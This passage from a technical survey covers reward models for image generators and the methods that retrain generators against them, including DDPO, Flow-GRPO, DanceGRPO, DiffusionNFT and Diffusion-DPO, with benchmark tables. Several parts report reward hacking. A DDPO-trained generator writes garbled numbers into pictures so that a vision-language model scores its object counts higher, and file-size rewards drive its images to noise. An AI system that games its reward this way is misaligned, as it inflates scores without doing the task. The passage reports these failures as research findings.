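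The same calculation, run backwards, gives an upper limit on how often a scorer can match a random rater. If raters agree 78.1% of the time, as on HPDv2, the limit is 87.5%, or lower if some pairs divide people more than others. For ImageReward's raters, who agreed 65.3% of the time, the limit is about 78%. ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1% was therefore level with an individual rater but well below the limit.

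When the test label is the average opinion of a group, the limit on accuracy rises to 100%, because each pair has only one right answer. Wu and colleagues found that a single rater matched the group's average ranking 85.0% of the time, slightly more often than HPSv2 did. HPSv3 later reached 85.4% on this test, so for images from 2022 and 2023 it predicts the group's opinion about as well as one trained rater.

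### What HPSv3 changed

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The paper also introduced HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons that includes images from newer generators. On the HPDv3 test, HPSv3 was 76.9% accurate, compared with 65.3% for HPSv2.

This result required both the new network and the new data. CLIP reached 63.5% when trained on all of the new data, and Qwen2-VL reached 66.6% when trained only on HPDv2. Model size also mattered. A 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached only 66.3% with the full data and did worse than CLIP on the ImageReward test.

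The new data includes 57,759 high-quality photographs. HPDv2 already had about 28,000 photographs, but they were everyday pictures, and Ma and colleagues wanted examples of the highest quality. They gathered about 5 million images from the internet and planned to filter them by aesthetic score. LAION's predictor turned out to be strongly biased toward oil paintings, which is consistent with the high scores it gives European paintings in the Metropolitan Museum. They therefore trained a replacement on 20,000 newly rated images. It also scores images without considering a prompt, and they used it to select the top tenth of each subject category. A vision-language model described each remaining photograph, generators made images from the descriptions, and raters compared those images with each other and with the original.

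HPSv3 also gives each image a mean score and a standard deviation, which together describe a bell curve of possible scores. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the first image is the average of sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are scores drawn from the two images' curves. If the means differ by 2 and there is no uncertainty, the probability that the rater prefers the higher-scoring image is 0.88. With a standard deviation of 1.5 for each image, it falls to about 0.77. The model can therefore predict a probability closer to 0.5 for a difficult pair, so a rater's surprising choice changes the model less.

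This improved accuracy only slightly over the same network with an ordinary score, from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3 and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic. One plausible reason is that Ma and colleagues had already removed most of the contested pairs from their own data.

### The raters and pairs HPSv3 left out

Before joining, each rater had to pass a test. Twenty professional artists had judged 600 pairs, agreeing about 80% of the time, and applicants had to match their verdict on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. Someone guessing would pass about once in 170 attempts, so the test effectively removes careless people. It also removes people with different taste, since an applicant who agrees with the artists on 70% of pairs overall fails about three times in four.

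Of those who passed, 89% were aged 18 to 40, with the largest group (39%) aged 21 to 30, and 56% were women. Ma and colleagues present this mix as a strength because such raters know current fashions and represent "fashion-conscious consumers". That may suit an advertising company, but the group is too narrow to be a good basis for a general measure of what people like.

Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each pair. Ma and colleagues set an agreement threshold of 90% for the dataset and trained on pairs with a confidence of at least 95%. This confidence cannot simply be the share of raters who agreed, because one published example has a confidence of 0.98 even though only eight of its nine raters agreed.

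As a simplified example of such a filter, suppose nine people judge every pair of images, and a pair stays in the data only if at least eight agree. If 90% of the population prefers image a to image b, the pair stays in 77% of the time. If only 60% prefers a, it stays in about 7% of the time, and a is the winner in 95% of those cases. A scorer trained on these remaining 60–40 pairs would learn to predict that nearly everyone prefers a, although 40% of people prefer b.

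The remaining pairs have reliable labels, and many of the rejected pairs probably contained two images of equal quality. But the filtering also removes pictures that people disagree about, and among the contest photographs that Murray and colleagues studied, those tended to have unusual styles or subjects. The scorer's training data therefore contains little evidence about such pictures and no record of the disagreement.

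The filter covered only part of the training data. About 620,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and users of the commercial generator Midjourney. Another 250,000 came from HPDv2 and were selected using a scorer trained on hand-picked examples.

### Separating the reasons for a choice

A single score combines an image's appeal with its fit to the prompt, without showing how much each contributed. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced MPS, a model that separately scores aesthetics, fit to the prompt, amount of detail and overall preference. Its training data contains 918,315 choices across these four criteria. For each criterion, MPS hides the irrelevant words of the prompt before scoring the image.

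Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, split the judgement much further. They wrote 61 yes-or-no questions about images, covering matters such as lighting, composition, detail and anatomy, and collected about 3 million answers from raters for 48,000 images. (A video version has 64 questions.) They then trained a vision-language model to answer the questions, and gave each question a fixed weight:

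score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₆₁a₆₁

Each a is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Xu and colleagues found the weights by fitting the Bradley–Terry rule to the differences between the two sets of answers in each of 44,000 pairs with known human choices.

Suppose fine detail has a weight of 0.5 and correct hands 0.8. If image a has fine detail but bad hands, image b has correct hands but lacks fine detail, and all other answers match, then b wins by 0.3. Anyone can see why b won and check whether its hands are correct. A developer who thinks the model cares too much about detail can lower that weight without retraining the network. Xu and colleagues also compared the answers for winning and losing images in Pick-a-Pic and saw which qualities its users' choices favoured.

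A score can be traced back to the answers but no further, because the vision-language model that produces them is as hard to inspect as any other network. The weights are also harder to interpret than they look. Sharp images tend to have good detail, so the fitting procedure can divide the credit between questions about sharpness and detail almost arbitrarily. Because each weight is fixed, fine detail adds as much to the score of a simple logo as to that of a landscape, a limitation shared with LAION's weighted sum.

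Raters gave the same answer to these small questions about 89% of the time, compared with 65% to 78% for overall preferences. These figures aren't directly comparable, because two people will often agree on a question whose answer is nearly always yes.

VisionReward lost little accuracy in exchange for its openness. It scored 81.7% on HPDv2, slightly below HPSv2 and MPS. On 500 new image pairs, excluding ties, it scored 59.5% against PickScore's 57.6%, a lead of fewer than ten pairs.

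### Generators as scorers

In 2026, two research groups asked whether they could build a generator's reward model from the generator itself. They reasoned that a network able to produce realistic images must already represent lighting, structure and composition in its internal features. CLIP learned mainly to match images with captions, so it may capture a picture's content better than its quality.

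In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the last three layers of the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and added a small network that outputs a score. They trained the model, which has about 2 billion parameters, on pairs of images with varying amounts of noise added to both, so it can score a picture that the generator has only half finished. Its accuracy on the HPDv3 test was 74.0% for clean images, 73.0% at a middle noise level and 65.1% at a high one.

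DRM beat the 2-billion-parameter version of HPSv3 on all four standard tests but trailed the 7-billion-parameter version on three of them. The generator's earlier training helped. With the same image size and one pass through the data, the network reached 71.9% on HPDv3 when it started from the generator's weights and 59.3% when it started from random weights.

Scoring unfinished images allows best-of-N selection at each step. The software makes several candidates for the next state and continues from the highest-scoring one. With six candidates, the average HPSv3 score of the finished images rose from 8.95 to 9.49, and the time per image rose from 2.9 to 9.8 seconds. DRM and HPSv3 were trained on largely the same comparisons, so the higher score is weak evidence that people would see an improvement.

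Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, built their reward model on a larger generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has about 8 billion parameters. They add a little noise to each image, because the generator was trained on noisy input, and read the generator's internal features at four depths. A small network combines these features into a score. The team trained the model on the same mixture of data as HPSv3, which makes the comparison between the two unusually fair. DiT-Reward scored higher than HPSv3 on all four tests, by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

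The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each test is named after the dataset it comes from.

| Scorer | Year | Built on | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 2022 | CLIP, no prompt | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 2023 | BLIP | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| HPS | 2023 | CLIP | 61.2 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| PickScore | 2023 | CLIP | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
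| HPSv2 | 2023 | CLIP | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| MPS | 2024 | CLIP | 67.5 | 63.1 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | Vision-language model | 66.8 | 65.1 or 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| DRM | 2026 | Generator | 64.1 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 74.0 |
| DiT-Reward | 2026 | Generator | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |

Ma and colleagues reported 72.8% for HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic, but Yang and colleagues got 65.1% when they ran the released model with the test's original scoring rules. The gap could come from different treatment of ties. Zhang and colleagues compare DRM's 73.4% with the higher HPSv3 figure, so DRM's result probably shouldn't be compared with DiT-Reward's 66.7%.

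Newer models have surpassed most of the results from 2023 and 2024, but progress has been uneven. The large improvement is on HPDv3, and the three newest models were all trained on choices from that dataset. PickScore still leads on Pick-a-Pic under the original rules, and MPS still leads on ImageReward by half a point. When Ma and colleagues trained the HPSv3 network on one older dataset at a time, the version trained on Pick-a-Pic did best on Pick-a-Pic, and the same was true for ImageReward and HPDv2. Much of what these models learn is specific to the people who made the choices and the instructions they were given.

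Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user identifiers, so researchers can also model individual users' preferences. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most comparisons and tests each one on 50 held-out choices from that user.

Two scorers with similar accuracy can steer a generator in different directions. Yang and colleagues retrained one copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with DiT-Reward and another with HPSv3, and had the vision-language models GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rate the results at 18 points during training. The DiT-Reward copy got the higher overall rating every time, mainly for realism, detail and visual quality. The HPSv3 copy followed prompts slightly better, but drifted more towards bright, saturated, high-contrast pictures. GPT-5's average rating was 7.41 for the DiT-Reward copy, 7.29 for the original generator and 7.18 for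 the HPSv3 copy.

Ranking whole generators is easier than judging single images, because mistakes on single images partly cancel out over thousands of prompts. Ma and colleagues compared several scorers' rankings of 11 generators with a human ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are identical. HPSv3 reached 0.94, and even the LAION predictor reached 0.76. A high correlation is therefore poor evidence that a scorer judges single images reliably.

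### Music

Developers of music generators use the same method. In *MusicRL* (2024), Cideron, Girgin and colleagues at Google collected about 300,000 pairwise choices from users of the generator MusicLM, trained a reward model on them and retrained the generator to score higher on that model. Listeners preferred the new version to the original. Sound quality and fit to the prompt explained only part of their preferences, which is unsurprising because a request for workout music could mean techno or a guitar solo. Collecting comparisons takes longer for music than for images, since raters can view two images in seconds but have to listen to two clips one after the other.

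## DDPO and Flow-GRPO: training an image generator to raise its score

Reward models score finished pictures, but a generator makes each picture in dozens of small steps, and retraining it means changing those steps. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to use the final score to change them, called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). Many later methods either build on DDPO or try to avoid its drawbacks.

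### Image generation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning improves a system's decisions using only a measure of how things turned out. DDPO fits image generation into this form:

- The state is the prompt, the number of the current step and the noisy image so far.
- The action is the next, slightly less noisy image.
- The reward is zero until the last step, when the finished picture gets its score.

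To learn from the reward, the software has to calculate how likely the generator was to take the steps it took. This is impractical for a finished picture, because countless noisy paths could have led to it, but it is easy for a single step. In the samplers that Black and colleagues used, the network predicts the next image and the software adds a little random noise, so each value in the next image follows a bell curve centred on the prediction. The formula for the curve gives the exact probability of the step.

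If n steps lead from pure noise x₀ to the finished picture xₙ, the policy gradient is

direction of training = average of [ r(xₙ) × Σ ∇ log p(xₖ | xₖ₋₁, prompt) ]

The sum is over the n steps, and ∇ stands for the effect of a small change in each of the network's weights. The average is taken over pictures from the current generator.

For one pixel, the network might predict 0.30 while the random draw gives 0.35. Training then moves the prediction slightly towards 0.35 if the finished picture scores above average, and slightly away from it if the picture scores below average. Most of these random draws don't affect the score, so the changes they cause cancel out over many pictures.

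Rewards have to be compared with an average because the LAION aesthetic score is always positive. Without an adjustment, training would move the model's predictions towards even the worst picture, and the stronger push towards better pictures would show only over a very large sample. Black and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the rewards for each prompt, subtracted it from every new reward, and divided the result by the standard deviation.

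### What happened to DDPO's pictures

Black and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion 1.4, making 256 pictures per round. Their simplest reward was file size, which software can measure exactly. Users can't ask for it in a prompt because captions almost never mention it. When they rewarded small JPEG files, the generator removed the backgrounds from its animal pictures and smoothed the animals. When they rewarded large files, it added sharp edges and fine noise, and with longer training the pictures became pure noise.

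To train for the aesthetic score, Black and colleagues used prompts naming 45 common animals. The pictures changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings, which fits the predictor's high scores for paintings. For the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored pictures. A form of reward guidance reached only 6.14 and took almost two minutes per picture, compared with four seconds for the retrained generator. Black and colleagues measured the retrained generator's gain with the same predictor they had trained it on, so the gain is weak evidence that people preferred the drawings.

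To compute the reward for matching the prompt, a vision-language model called LLaVA described each picture, and a second program measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained. The prompts put animals in unlikely situations, such as a dolphin riding a bike, which the original generator never managed to draw. Training on that prompt alone would probably never have worked, because every attempt failed and so gave no useful signal. It improved because Black and colleagues trained on many prompts together, and the easier ones helped with the harder ones. The improvement also extended to new animals and activities, including a duck taking an exam.

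Nearly all of these pictures became more cartoon-like, although the reward was for content, not style. Black and colleagues suggest that the original training images more often showed such scenes as cartoons, or that LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily.

Training went worse on prompts asking for a certain number of animals, where the generator began to write something like the number into the picture. One result has "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The score went up because LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of the count. Black and colleagues had no general remedy for such failures. For each method, they chose the last saved version of the generator before the pictures deteriorated, so their published samples show each method at its best.

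DPOK, a similar method that another team developed at the same time, used ImageReward as its reward, added a KL penalty, and mostly trained a separate generator for each prompt. Black and colleagues trained one generator on four of DPOK's prompts without the penalty and got higher scores than DPOK on all four. The comparison is rough because they took DPOK's results from its paper, which reported only one point in training. Their run also showed why a held-out reward is useful. As the generator trained on ImageReward, the LAION score for "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures.

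### Working backwards through the reward model

DDPO gets one number per picture. But most reward models are neural networks, and software can calculate how a small change to any pixel would alter their scores. The chain rule then connects the score to the generator's weights:

effect of a weight on the score = Σ (effect of each pixel on the score × effect of the weight on that pixel)

A 512 by 512 pixel colour picture has 786,432 values, and the gradient shows how changing each one would affect the score. DDPO has to learn this by trying random variations. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), the gradient method DRaFT reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning on Stable Diffusion.

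The calculation runs back through every generation step and needs the network's intermediate results from each. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), which introduced the method AlignProp, puts the memory needed for a straightforward version at several terabytes. The practical methods therefore shorten the chain:

- ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published together with ImageReward, stops at a random late step, has the network jump straight to a finished picture, and works back through that jump only.
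- DRaFT, from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), can work back through all the steps or only the last K.
- AlignProp works back through a randomly chosen number of steps.

Shortening the chain can even help. The handbook *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) reports that DRaFT learned substantially more from each picture when it went back only one step. However, a picture's layout settles in the early steps, which a short chain never reaches. Training still changes the output of those steps, because every step uses the same network weights, but no gradient from the score guides those changes.

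Training with the reward's gradient also requires a reward that changes smoothly. If the reward is a count of giraffes, slightly changing one pixel almost always leaves it the same, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. The same problem rules out most rewards based on fixed rules. LaSRO works around this by training a second network to imitate such a reward and using that network's gradient instead.

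### Adding randomness to a flow model

DDPO depends on a random draw at each step, but flow models normally have none. The same starting noise always leads to the same picture, so there are no alternative steps to compare and no bell curve from which to calculate probabilities. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) both solved this in May 2025. Liu and Liu had also led the study comparing video ratings with paired judgements.

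Both add fresh noise at every step and remove some of the old noise to make room for it. With time t running from 0 for noise to 1 for the finished picture, as before, and a step of size h, the update is

next image = current image + h × velocity − h × σ² / (2(1 − t)) × estimated old noise + σ√h × fresh noise

The first two terms on the right are the ordinary flow step. The current image minus t times the velocity is an estimate of the old noise. σ controls the amount of randomness.

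Flow-GRPO trains with ten steps, so h is 0.1, and halfway through the process its σ is 0.7. At that point the image is half picture and half noise. If the network estimates the noise perfectly, an ordinary step would reduce the noise from 0.5 to 0.40. The new rule reduces the old noise to 0.35 and adds 0.22 of fresh noise. Independent noises add up by their squares, so the total is √(0.35² + 0.22²), or about 0.41. This is close to the 0.40 that the network was trained to handle at that stage, and the small excess disappears as the steps get shorter. Liu and colleagues prove that in this limit the distribution of images at every stage is the same as with ordinary steps.

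The change also makes the KL penalty quick to compute. The bell curves of the new and original generators have the same width at each step, so the divergence between them is a constant times the squared difference between the two predicted velocities.

### Comparing each picture with its group

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, came from language models. The generator makes several pictures for one prompt, and the software compares each reward with the others:

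advantage = (reward − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For example, four pictures of a castle get rewards of 5, 6, 7 and 6. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 1.4 and 0. Training makes the steps that produced the third picture more likely and those that produced the first less likely. The other two pictures have advantages of 0, so training doesn't push their steps in either direction.

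Comparing rewards only among outputs for the same prompt suits reward models fitted to preference pairs, because their scores for different prompts are not comparable. Black and colleagues had already adjusted rewards for each prompt in DDPO, although Xue and colleagues describe it as comparing rewards across all prompts. DDPO's adjustment used a running average for each prompt, which worked with a few hundred recurring prompts. Xue and colleagues trained on more than 10,000 prompts and generated a group of outputs for each, so they could calculate an average even for a prompt that appeared only once.

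When a group's pictures are about equally good, dividing by the standard deviation may make the generator learn mainly from noise in the reward model. For example, rewards of 6.00, 6.01, 6.02 and 6.01 produce exactly the same advantages as 5, 6, 7 and 6, although the reward model's errors are probably much larger than 0.01.

Training often uses one batch of pictures for several updates. At each update, the algorithm divides each step's probability under the current weights by its probability under the weights that produced the batch. It stops rewarding changes that take this ratio outside a narrow band around 1.

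### What Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three separate rewards. The first came from GenEval, an automated test in which an object detector checks the number, colours and positions of objects. The second measured how accurately the picture reproduced the requested text. The third was PickScore. Each group had 24 pictures.

| Test | Before | After |
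|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 63% | 95% |
| GenEval, counting | 50% | 95% |
| GenEval, position | 24% | 99% |
| GenEval, attributes on the right objects | 52% | 86% |
| GenEval-style prompts with new kinds of object | 64% | 90% |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |
| Accuracy of written text | 59% | 92% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84% on GenEval, but Flow-GRPO's training prompts came from the same templates as the test. Its gains on new objects and larger counts are smaller but clearly positive, and they are better evidence of a general skill. On GenEval2, a newer and harder test, the same training raised the score only from 18.1 to 23.4, according to *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models* (Khan, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

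With PickScore as the reward, the average score rose from 21.72 to 23.31. When two pictures' scores differ by that much, PickScore predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring one 83% of the time. No human raters checked this prediction, which comes from the same scorer used in training.

Liu and colleagues found that with a KL penalty, training took longer but reached about the same reward, with better or more varied pictures. Without the penalty, Flow-GRPO still reached 95% on GenEval, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, it fell only to 4.01. In the PickScore run, removing the penalty did not lower the quality measures, but different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures. These results differ from earlier work cited by Black and colleagues, which suggested that a KL penalty may do no more than stopping training early.

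Making the pictures takes up much of the training time, so Liu and colleagues used 10 steps per picture during training instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast. They kept 40 steps for finished images. The 10-step pictures had blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO only depends on how good the pictures in a group are relative to each other.

DanceGRPO gives all the pictures in a group the same starting noise, so they differ only because of the randomness added during denoising. Xue and colleagues introduced this after runs with different starting noise became unstable and led to reward hacking in video. They also trained on a random 60% of the denoising steps to save time.

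On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO raised the average score on HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2) from 0.239 to 0.365, while DDPO reached 0.297 and ReFL 0.357. ReFL came close, so DanceGRPO's main advantage is probably that it works with more kinds of reward. Xue and colleagues also converted the HPSv2.1 score to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.28, and the generator still learned from it.

The results for FLUX were more mixed. Training on HPSv2.1 alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372, but the GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561 and the pictures looked unnatural and "oily". When Xue and colleagues added a second reward, CLIP's measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, HPSv2.1 rose only to 0.343, but GenEval improved to 0.687. They calculated the advantages for each reward separately before adding them, so that neither reward dominated just because of its scale.

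Artists compared pictures for 240 prompts and preferred the retrained FLUX, which is more direct evidence than any of the automatic scores. But Xue and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default, saying it made little difference to performance, and their examples show pictures that are more alike after training. Comparing single pictures would not reveal this loss of variety.

### DiffusionNFT: learning from good and bad pictures

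Flow-GRPO has to store every step of every picture and use a sampler with added randomness. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids both by returning to the ordinary training method for flow models. It generates a group of pictures with any sampler and keeps only the finished pictures and their rewards. It then mixes fresh noise into the pictures and trains the network to predict the velocity.

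The difference is in how it treats bad pictures. The software first converts each reward into a number r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a picture at the group average. In the simplest setting, the loss is

loss = r × (new velocity − true velocity)² + (1 − r) × (2 × old velocity − new velocity − true velocity)²

Here "old" refers to the generator that made the pictures. If it predicts a velocity of 1.0 for some pixel and the true value for a picture is 1.2, the loss is smallest at the following new velocities:

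- 1.2 for a very good picture, with r = 1
- 1.0 for an average one, with r = 0.5
- 0.8 for a very bad one, with r = 0

Training moves the model's prediction toward good pictures and away from bad ones by the same amount, while average pictures have no effect. When Zheng and colleagues removed the push away from bad pictures, the rewards collapsed almost immediately.

In direct comparisons on four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. It raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 rounds, while Flow-GRPO needed over 5,000 to reach 0.95. A user would notice a smaller improvement, because the starting score of 0.24 was measured without classifier-free guidance, which Stable Diffusion normally uses. Guidance runs the network both with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, and with it the original model scores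 0.63. Zheng and colleagues trained without guidance, and the retrained model no longer needs it, so generating each picture also takes less computation.

They then trained one generator on five rewards, including PickScore, HPSv2.1, GenEval and spelling. It reached 0.94 on GenEval and also improved on three held-out scorers. The ImageReward score, for example, rose from 0.85 for the original generator with guidance to 1.49. But ImageReward was trained on similar comparisons to PickScore and HPSv2.1, so it may share their errors. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch, so they need fewer steps.

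### Rewards before the picture is finished

Flow-GRPO gives every step in generating a picture the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. If the early steps produce a good composition and a late step spoils a hand, the low score makes all of those steps less likely. These errors average out over enough pictures, but they slow learning. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

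DenseGRPO addresses it by scoring the intermediate stages. The generator first has to complete the picture from each stage, because ordinary reward models can't judge heavy noise, and this takes a lot of computation. Several teams in 2026 instead trained scorers that evaluate the generator's unfinished work directly, as DRM does. Most current generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. A scorer for noisy latents works without running the remaining steps or the decoder.

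Khan and colleagues built such a scorer, DeFlowCritic, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They wanted it to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, which general preference data teaches only indirectly. They generated pictures with GPT-Image-1.5, kept about 5,000 good ones and wrote several wrong prompts for each. For a picture of a pink cat and yellow scissors, a prompt with one wrong colour gets 0.75, one with two wrong colours gets 0.5, and one with both objects wrong gets 0. When training the generator, the software compares the latents in a group separately at each step, so every step gets its own advantage. The earliest latents are too noisy to judge, so the generator first denoises them further.

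The table compares training methods for the same generator. HPSv3 measures image quality, and "fast" means training without guidance or a KL penalty.

| Training | GenEval2 | HPSv3 on GenEval2 prompts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 6.66 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 23.4 | 7.13 | 1 |
| Fast Flow-GRPO | 22.7 | 4.45 | 0.1 |
| Fast Flow-GRPO with added aesthetic score | 12.5 | 6.89 | 0.12 |
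| Fast Flow-GRPO with DeFlowCritic | 21.4 | 8.07 | 0.1 |

The tenfold saving in time comes from the fast settings, since plain fast Flow-GRPO is just as quick. DeFlowCritic prevents the loss of picture quality that those settings otherwise cause. Adding the LAION score instead left the generator worse at following prompts than before any training. Some of DeFlowCritic's advantage may come from the pictures it learned from. Khan and colleagues had discarded 25–30% of GPT-Image-1.5's output for errors or unwanted styles, including dark and cartoon-like pictures, so the scorer also reflects their taste and GPT-Image-1.5's style.

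Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, reduce the computation that the gradient route needs. They add a latent scorer, a small trainable part that reads the internal features of a frozen generator and predicts how an existing reward model would rank the finished pictures. The scorer's gradient shows at each step which small change to the latent would raise the predicted score. The method adds this change to the original generator's next step and trains a copy of the generator to reproduce the result. No calculation has to run back through the whole chain, so the early steps get direct guidance too. They report better results than online reinforcement learning with up to 33 times fewer GPU hours. Because the scorer imitates an existing reward model, it will tend to copy that model's mistakes.

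Generators that make a picture in a single step have no series of decisions to train. *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (Wang, Cheng and Ying, 2026) introduces a method for them that needs only pictures and scores. It gives more weight to high-scoring pictures from both the current and the original generator, and trains the generator to move its outputs towards them. The original generator's pictures help preserve styles that training might otherwise lose. The method raised the GenEval score of the one-step generator SANA Sprint from 0.73 to 0.80. When Wang and colleagues trained with HPSv2 instead, DRaFT and another gradient method produced heavily stylised pictures, while the new method kept most of the original realism.

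## Diffusion-DPO: learning from comparisons without a separate reward model

DDPO, Flow-GRPO and similar methods need a scorer to rate each new picture. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the generator directly on preference pairs, without a scorer. They adapted it from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published for language models the same year. The training data is a fixed set of human choices, so the generator doesn't have to make pictures during training.

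### Turning the objective round

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective for a given prompt:

p(x) = q(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of image x under the best generator and the reference model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward r in terms of the two generators:

r(x) = β log(p(x)/q(x)) + β log Z

An image has a high reward if the new generator makes it much more often than the reference model did. Nobody can calculate Z, which is a sum over every possible image. But the Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both images because they share a prompt. As *FestDPO* sets out, Z therefore cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry loss:

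loss = −log sigmoid( β log(p(winner)/q(winner)) − β log(p(loser)/q(loser)) )

The only unknown left is p, the generator in training, so fitting a reward and training the generator become one operation.

With the same preferences and β, minimizing this loss would produce the same generator as reinforcement learning with a perfect reward model. Leaving out the reward model therefore does not help preserve variety when β is low.

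### Denoising errors in place of probabilities

This loss needs the probability of a finished picture, which is as impractical to calculate here as it was for DDPO. According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), Wallace and colleagues avoided this calculation by writing the loss for the whole path from noise to picture, then moving the averaging over paths and steps outside the logarithm. This gives an upper bound on the loss and allows training on one random step at a time. They also replaced the generator's own paths, which nobody can recover from a finished picture, with paths made by adding noise to that picture. This is an approximation, so the final loss is no longer strictly a bound on the original one.

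Each denoising step follows a bell curve, so comparing probabilities comes down to comparing squared errors. The loss that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, write out can be split into two lines:

gain(x) = ‖ε − ε_ref(xₜ)‖² − ‖ε − ε_new(xₜ)‖²

loss = −log sigmoid( βT × [gain(winner) − gain(loser)] )

- xₜ is the image x with noise added, at a randomly chosen step t.
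- ε is the noise that the software added.
- ε_ref(xₜ) and ε_new(xₜ) are the reference model's and the new generator's predictions of that noise, given the prompt.
- ‖…‖² is the squared error over all the values in the prediction.
- T is the number of noise steps, and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

The gain is positive when the new generator removes noise from an image better than the reference model does. Training raises this gain for the preferred image relative to the rejected one. (Flow-DPO, the version for flow models, compares errors in the predicted velocity instead.)

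In an example pair with invented errors, βT is 500, and the reference model's error is 0.120 on the preferred image and 0.110 on the rejected one. At the start, the new generator is a copy of the reference model, so both gains are zero, the predicted probability of the human choice is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the new generator's errors are 0.118 and 0.111. The gains are then 0.002 and −0.001, and multiplying their difference of 0.003 by 500 gives 1.5. The predicted probability rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20.

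Generators that finish a picture in one or a few steps often have no such denoising steps to compare. *FestDPO* instead makes one batch of pictures with the new generator and another with the original, and estimates each probability from how close those pictures are to the winner and the loser in another network's embedding space. This is practical because the generators are fast.

### The first results with Stable Diffusion XL

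Wallace and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), using the 851,000 pairs in the later release of Pick-a-Pic. In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) tested the released SDXL version on 3,200 prompts. Its images had an average PickScore of 22.95, compared with 22.59 for the original SDXL. For a gap that size, PickScore predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring picture 59% of the time. ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.08, and the LAION score hardly changed.

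*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tested SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark. ImageReward rose about half as much, from 0.90 to 1.02, and PickScore did not rise, so the size of the improvement depends on the test settings. ImageReward is the better evidence because PickScore was fitted to choices from the same website as Diffusion-DPO's training pairs.

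In an early test with human voters, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), Stability AI researchers applied Diffusion-DPO to their own models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. They trained small added matrices and left the original weights unchanged. About three people voted on each of 128 prompts, giving roughly 384 votes per comparison and a margin of error of about five percentage points. The researchers concluded that the method worked for human preference. They also describe the tuned models' images as generally more attractive, with better-spelled text.

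According to *InPO* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images alone works well for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but makes SDXL considerably worse, because SDXL's own pictures are better than those in Pick-a-Pic. Diffusion-DPO still improves SDXL. A generator can learn from a comparison between two pictures that are both worse than its own, as long as what makes one better than the other would also improve the generator's pictures. Diffusion-DPO has no such advantage on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where plain fine-tuning beat it on all five scorers in tests by Fu and colleagues.

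### Weaknesses of fixed comparisons

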